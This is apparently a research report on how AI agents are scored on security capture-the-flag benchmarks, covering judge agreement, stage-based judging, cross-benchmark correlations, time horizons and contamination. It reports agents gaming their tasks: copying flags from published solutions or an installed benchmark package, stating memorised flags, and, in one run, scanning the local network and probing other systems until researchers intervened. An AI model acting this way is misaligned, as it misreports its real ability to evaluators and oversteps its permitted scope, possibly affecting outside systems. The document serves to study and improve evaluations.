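In two cases, an agent got the flag without solving the challenge as intended. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it was supposed to attack, and instead copied the flag from a written solution in the organisers' public repository. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, but it called the challenge "well-known" and stated the correct flag. In both runs, a technical fault made the intended task impossible from the start, and ordinary scoring would have hidden both the fault and the shortcut.

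When agents search beyond their target, their actions may also have effects outside the benchmark. In one DeepRed run where the target machine had been shut down, the agent scanned the local network and probed other systems until the researchers stopped it.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags from demonstrated attacks, every model's score fell by 17 to 23 percentage points. This rule is too strict for some challenges, such as those in cryptography, where an agent may legitimately calculate the answer without attacking anything. Answers that human reviewers accepted as worked out account for about eight points of the average fall.

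The order of the models also changed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order, and it was close to zero on the Hack The Box challenges. With only six models, small score differences can change the order considerably.

Cybench had the largest share of flags without adequate support, at 31.0%, compared with 8.6% for CTFTiny. Removing a few faulty challenges wouldn't solve the problem, because only five exposed the flag to all six models. On a third of the 196 challenges where agents obtained at least one flag, some models solved the challenge properly and others didn't, even after the researchers credited valid calculations.

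Simple automatic checks can't replace reading the trace. One check searched for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 28.2% of the genuine solutions and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it hardly distinguished them. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or reveal a flag left in plain view.

The reading relied on two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Security researchers then reclassified 92 flags without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that found a demonstrated attack and 86.7% of those that did not. If the researchers were right in every disagreement and each misjudged flag belonged in the opposite group, the share of demonstrated attacks would fall only from 73% to about 70%.

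### How well judges agree with people

HORIZON and DeepRed report their judges' agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two readers each label 60% of failures "planning" and 40% "other". If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree 52% of the time. If they actually agree on 81%, κ is 0.60. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

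In HORIZON, two experts labelled 40 failed runs and agreed with a κ of 0.61. The automated judge reached 0.84 with one expert, also on 40 runs. The researchers calibrated the judge before using it on all the traces, which may have fitted it to that expert's way of labelling, so the higher score doesn't show that the second expert would accept its labels. A sample of 40 also contains few of the rarer failures, so the 0.84 mostly reflects how well the judge labels common ones.

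DeepRed's checkpoints were easier to agree on. Four people labelled 60 traces, two people per trace, and their agreement averaged κ = 0.78. The traces were too long for most judges, so one model summarized each trace and another judged the summary. The researchers tried 12 such pairs of models.

| Summary written by | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Grok 4.1 Fast as judge | GPT-4.1 Nano as judge |
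|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.11 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best judge with Gemini's summaries and worse than chance with Grok's. The researchers suggest that weak summaries erased or distorted the evidence. Missing evidence alone should push κ towards zero, not below it, so Grok's summaries may also have reported progress wrongly. The best result, 0.72, is probably slightly too high, because it was the highest of all 12 pairs compared on the same traces.

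A judge can also adopt the agent's misunderstandings. DeepRed's agents write down their current theory and plans every five steps, and the summaries draw on these notes. If the notes include an agent's false belief that it has gained access, the judge may treat that belief as evidence of access. Milner and colleagues reduced this risk by having their judges label each step using only the action and its result.

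Stated reasoning also doesn't prove why an agent acted. A model can give a plausible reason for an action it would have taken anyway. DeepSeek's remark that a challenge was well-known suggests that it remembered the flag, but the trace can't show where the flag came from. To test a cause, researchers have to change what the agent knows and see whether its behaviour changes, as they did with the rescue and placebo messages.

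### Judging a run in stages

A judge may overlook the decisive mistake if it reads a whole trace at once, or penalise a harmless retry if it scores each action separately. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each run into stages. Before the run, a language model drafts several plans from the task's instructions and tools. The milestones that appear in most of the valid plans, and their required order, become the reference. An agent can thus take different routes without losing credit.

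When the agent reaches a milestone, DynSTEER reviews the part of the run that led to it. Simple code handles stages that follow clear successes, and language models examine weak or uncertain aspects more closely. The system can also stop a run after a dangerous action, persistently poor work or a long period without progress.

Shi and colleagues compared this method with whole-trace judging on the same runs from ToolSandbox and SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100.

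| Benchmark and method | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3-Max | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, whole trace | 78.8 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| ToolSandbox, stages | 73.4 | 71.1 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, whole trace | 69.5 | 63.6 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, stages | 77.4 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 61.9 |

Stage-by-stage review separated the models more clearly, raising the paper's measure of separation from 0.027 to 0.050 on ToolSandbox and from 0.032 to 0.086 on SWE-bench Pro.

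However, greater separation doesn't mean the scores are more accurate. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved from last place to second, and the scores alone can't show which ranking is right. The researchers also report that their ToolSandbox milestones compared well with ones written by experts. This supports the choice of milestones but doesn't test the judge's scores.

Both methods used Qwen3-Max as the judge, and it was also one of the agents under test. It showed no obvious bias towards its own results, since it came last on ToolSandbox under stage-by-stage review. But as a judge it could still miss the kinds of mistakes it makes as an agent, and neither method used a second judge from another company to catch them.

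Stopping runs early saved about 18% of the steps on ToolSandbox and 8% on SWE-bench Pro, but this helps only if the stopped runs would have failed. In a long security challenge, an agent may go many steps without reaching a milestone and still succeed. One CTFExplorer service, for example, took six agents to solve, and a strict rule against stagnation could have ended the work before the sixth succeeded.

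## Whether scores on stateful tasks predict success on security challenges

No published study appears to have run many models on both general stateful tasks and state-dependent security challenges to check whether the same models do well on both. Such a comparison would be the best evidence on whether a model's score at handling orders in a simulated shop, for example, predicts its success on a security challenge with a login, a draft and a lockout.

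Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether scores on stateful tasks predict success on security challenges in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times per task. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a harness all eight shared, and in a harness from its developer. The benchmarks include CyberGym, which tests security skills, and GAIA2, which simulates events while the agent works.

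In a principal component analysis, a single weighted sum of benchmark scores captured most of the variation between systems. The researchers also picked 12 benchmarks such that the ranking of systems on each remaining benchmark correlated at 0.7 or more with the ranking on at least one of the 12.

A model that does well on general agent tasks will probably do well on security tasks too, but this prediction rests on a pattern across 54 benchmarks, which doesn't give the correlation for any one pair. Some specialised benchmarks, such as FinanceAgent, were hard to predict from the others. CyberGym's own tasks also vary a good deal. Rankings based on three representative tasks correlated at 0.75 with the full CyberGym ranking, compared with an average of 0.92 across benchmarks.

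Faulty tasks may also distort such comparisons. Human reviewers examined four GAIA2 tasks and found that Harbor's version never triggered the events the scoring code was waiting for, so every run timed out, however well the agent tracked the state.

### One general factor behind many benchmarks

Other studies also find that one factor explains much of the difference between models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the factor explains only about half of the variation in a broader collection.

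The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of this range. The five benchmarks behind the 90% figure test knowledge, mathematics and short programs, and none requires an agent to keep track of a session. Epoch AI's collection includes computer use and a factory simulation, but it is missing many scores, which the analysis estimated from similar models.

Epoch AI found a smaller second factor on which agent benchmarks such as OSWorld scored high, while vision tests and the hardest mathematics scored low. Several Claude models ranked at the top of this factor and GPT-5 ranked at the bottom. The factor was only borderline significant, but it suggests that agent work may depend partly on something other than general ability.

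The general factor may exist because models have one underlying ability that improves everything, or because developers work on many separate abilities at once. In the first case, a model that got better at tracking orders would probably also get better at tracking a login in a security test. In the second, the two scores would rise together only while developers worked on both, and a developer that trained its model only for customer service could raise the first score without the second. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the second explanation but regards its own evidence as weak.

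Correlations between pairs of benchmarks are also fairly high. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories. Its categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so it gives no separate figure for security. Some pairs have only five models in common. Wide gaps between the models' release dates raise the correlations, since almost any test would rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

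This may be why results for narrower groups of models can look so different. *APTBench* (2025) compared general benchmarks with four sets of agent tasks, including the retail and airline parts of *τ²-bench*. Most of the correlations were weak and negative. If the models compared have similar overall ability, small differences in their training can determine how they rank.

Prediction works better when researchers choose the test items for that purpose. *PACE* (2026) selects items from cheaper tests to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Verified. For models left out of the fitting, predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation above 0.80, and the method cost less than 1% as much as the full evaluation. But it requires existing scores on the target benchmark, so an evaluator would have to run a good number of models on state-dependent security challenges before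 using it to predict scores on them.

Even a high correlation wouldn't show that state handling is the reason some models do better at security. Let x be a model's score on stateful tasks, y its security score and g its overall ability. The correlation between x and y that remains when overall ability is held constant is

r_xy·g = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²) × (1 − r_yg²))

Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between benchmark scores and its own index of overall capability. If stateful tasks and security challenges each had that correlation with overall ability, overall ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 between them (0.90 × 0.90), and no correlation would remain after controlling for it. A stateful-task score would still help predict the security score, but a mathematics score equally correlated with overall ability would predict it just as well.

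Two benchmarks can also share a skill beyond the general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are linked in this way, probably because MMLU also contains science and mathematics questions. If handling state is a shared skill, stateful shop tasks and stateful security tasks should have a similar link that their stateless versions lack.

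### General and cyber time horizons

Another way to compare general and security ability is by the length of the tasks agents can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different durations. The 50% time horizon is the duration at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. AISI applies the same idea to its cyber tasks but uses an 80% success rate.

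In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks at the same success level. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate cyber study by Lyptus Research, which tested its tasks with ten security professionals.

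| Tasks | Estimate by | Period | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly software | AISI, from METR's results | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Cyber | AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The author calculated the last column. AISI's cyber estimate excludes Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the trend predicted. AISI doesn't yet know whether their results reflect a faster trend.

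General and cyber ability have therefore grown at broadly similar rates, but we can infer little from this about individual models. Any two abilities that improve with each generation will rise together, even if the best model at one is always mediocre at the other. The two tests also overlap, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists cybersecurity among the main kinds of task in its suite. AISI's cyber tasks are self-contained tests of skills such as web exploitation, and only some are likely to depend on session state.

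Time horizons can grow at similar rates in different fields and still differ greatly in length, as METR found. Lyptus Research estimated a time horizon of about three hours on cyber tasks for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, at 50% success and with a budget of two million tokens. AISI estimated 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 80% success and with 2.5 million tokens. These two estimates can't be compared directly because the models, tasks and success levels differ.

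Tasks that take a person the same time can also differ in how hard they are for a model. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a person needs for a security challenge would therefore be a poor guide to whether GPT-5 could solve it.

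The newest models are the hardest to compare. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

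AISI has even fewer long tasks, and the best models it tested solve nearly all of them. If two models are beyond the range of a test, their estimated horizons can't reliably show which is better, so those estimates add little to a correlation.

### What six systems can show

A small group of models gives little information even when all the scores are precise. Spearman's rank correlation shows why. Rank the systems on each benchmark, find the difference d between each system's two ranks, and calculate

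ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, have single-run scores on both the stateful tasks of E-Bench and the networks in AgentCyberRange. GPT-5.5 leads on both, so ρ is 1. But with two models and no ties, ρ can only be 1 or −1, so this result means nothing.

AnonVul has security scores for six systems, but no single stateful benchmark appears to have published scores for the same six model versions. The calculation for six systems therefore has to use two security benchmarks. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three older models in two security agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, on 180 past challenges from NYU CTF Bench and on challenges from five ongoing competitions. Each system had up to three attempts per challenge.

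| Model and agent | Past challenges | Rank | Live challenges | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 19.44% | 1 | 9.66% | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 17.22% | 2 | 6.82% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 14.44% | 3 | 5.11% | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 12.78% | 4 | 5.68% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 12.22% | 5 | 5.11% | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 10.56% | 6 | 5.11% | 5 | 1 |

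Three systems tie on the live challenges, so each gets the average of ranks 4, 5 and 6. By the author's arithmetic, Σd² is 6 and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.83

A calculation that allows exactly for the ties gives 0.82.

With six systems, ρ must reach 0.886 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Six systems can be ranked in 720 ways, and if two rankings without ties were unrelated, ρ would be at least 0.886 in either direction in 24 of those cases, or 3.3%. Including the next lower possible value, 0.829, raises this to 42 cases, or 5.8%. The correlation between these two sets of capture-the-flag challenges is just below 0.886, even though both were run with the same models and agents.

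The live scores are also close together. They correspond to 17, 12, 10, 9, 9 and 9 solved challenges out of 176, so solving one more would change some ranks. The six systems are three models, each tested twice, so they provide less evidence than six separate models would.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' scores on *τ²-bench*, a stateful benchmark, with their average scores on nine agent benchmarks. Kendall's tau was 0.333 (95% interval −0.515 to 0.852). This statistic is the share of model pairs in the same order on both measures minus the share in opposite orders, so 0.333 corresponds to ten pairs in the same order and five in opposite orders. None of the nine benchmarks tests security.

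When Hardy and colleagues replaced the plain average with an estimate that separates the model's effect from those of the harness and the benchmark, tau rose to 0.867 for the same six models. The intervals overlap widely, so this increase doesn't prove that the adjusted estimate predicts better, though that estimate also did better on three other benchmarks. With 20 models, a Spearman's ρ of only about 0.45 would be significant.

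### The effect of different harnesses

A model's scores on shop tasks and security challenges usually come from different harnesses. AnonVul ran the Claude models in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex and the other models in mini-swe-agent.

Hardy and colleagues measured the reliability of scores on nine benchmarks, defined as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between whatever is being ranked. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models regardless of harness. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability for models by at most about 0.10. Testing more harnesses would have raised it more.

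Low reliability also hides real relationships. If the errors in two scores are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two benchmarks. If both are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. A weak correlation between shop scores and security scores could therefore result from mismatched harnesses.

The Harbor results seem to suggest that harnesses matter less than models. After controlling for the benchmark, Shi and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst model was about five times as large as the gap between the best and worst harness. But their eight models ranged from GPT-5-nano to the leading models of early 2026, so we would expect large gaps between them. A harness that helps one model and hurts another can also change their ranking even if its average effect is near zero.

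### Knowledge, safeguards and answers found online

Security challenges require knowledge that a customer-service agent doesn't need, such as how a particular kind of flaw works, but knowledge tests are a poor substitute for the challenges themselves. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), models scored between 70% and 89% on security knowledge but 20% to 50% when they had to carry out security work. The correlation between scores on retail customer-service tasks and security scores could therefore depend heavily on whether the security scores come from knowledge tests or practical tasks.

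Even scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits eight security benchmarks, including SecBench, which reportedly has 47,910 questions. Only 3,000 of these are public, and the audit could use only the 661 that were multiple-choice and in English.

Safeguards can change a model's security score without affecting its shop score, as GPT-6 Astra's blocked runs on AnonVul show. If a study counted blocked runs as failures, a very capable model could rank last on security and first on shop tasks, and one such model can greatly lower a correlation across six models. In an official British and American comparison of Kimi K3 with leading closed models, the evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

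Security scores can also be too high because the model remembers the solution or finds it online. CTFusion was designed to avoid this by using competitions whose solutions aren't public yet. All agents compete under one team account, but each sees only its own progress. The software forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, to limit the effect on human competitors.

Across all six systems, the success rate was 14.4% on the past challenges and 6.3% on the live ones. This may be because the live challenges were harder. Lee and colleagues compared the difficulty ratings of the competitions and found them broadly similar, but these ratings apply to whole events and are a poor guide to the difficulty of individual challenges.

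When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its success rate on the past challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Its records contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of these the agent tried to copy the flag. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags. Some of the improvement may be legitimate, since human competitors also search for techniques.

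Lee and colleagues also tested D-CIPHER without web search, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they told the agents not to use prior knowledge of the challenges, the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This suggests some solutions came from memory. But the instruction ruled out "any pre-trained knowledge", so the agents may also have avoided using general security knowledge, which would have been legitimate.

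Inflated scores don't necessarily change the order of the models. GPT-4.1 ranked above Gemini, and Gemini above Claude, on both past and live challenges. Inflation distorts a correlation when it raises some models' scores more than others', for example because only some models saw the solutions in training or recognise the software, as in AnonVul, or because only some harnesses include web search.

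### A test that would isolate state handling

A better test would give each model an everyday task and a security challenge, each with and without state. In the fictional web shop, the agent would buy ten units with a single request in one version and through a draft order in the other. VAST already has suitable pairs of security challenges, in which the same flaw appears alone or behind a workflow. The evaluator would then compare how much each model's score drops when state is added. The table shows invented results for two models.

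| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, single request | 90% | 90% |
| Shop, with draft order | 80% | 50% |
| Security, flaw alone | 70% | 70% |
| Security, same flaw behind a draft | 60% | 30% |

Both models score equally well without state, so overall ability and security knowledge can't explain the differences in the other rows. When the tasks involve state, model A loses 10 points in each setting and model B loses 40. If losses in the shop matched losses in security across many models, the shop tasks would be measuring something that also affects security scores. That would not hold if model B lost 40 points in the shop but only 10 in security.

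Each model should use the same harness in all four versions, and the evaluator should repeat the whole test in at least one other harness. The tasks would have to be new and unpublished, and the agents should have no access to the open internet. The evaluator should report blocked runs separately and use the traces to check that agents reached the point where state matters. A fifth version could supply the workflow, as VAST's guide did, to separate failures to learn the rules from lost state.

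The tasks without state must be neither too easy nor too hard. A model that solves only 10% of them can lose at most 10 percentage points when state is added, however badly it handles state. Measuring each loss precisely also takes many runs, because the loss is the difference between two uncertain scores. With 100 independent runs of each version and success rates near 50%, the standard error is five points for each score and about seven for the loss.

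Testing 20 models on four versions in two harnesses, with 100 runs each, would take 16,000 runs. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computing for the roughly 300,000 runs in their comparison, or about a dollar per run. Long security runs often cost several dollars, but even at $5 each, the test would cost about $80,000.
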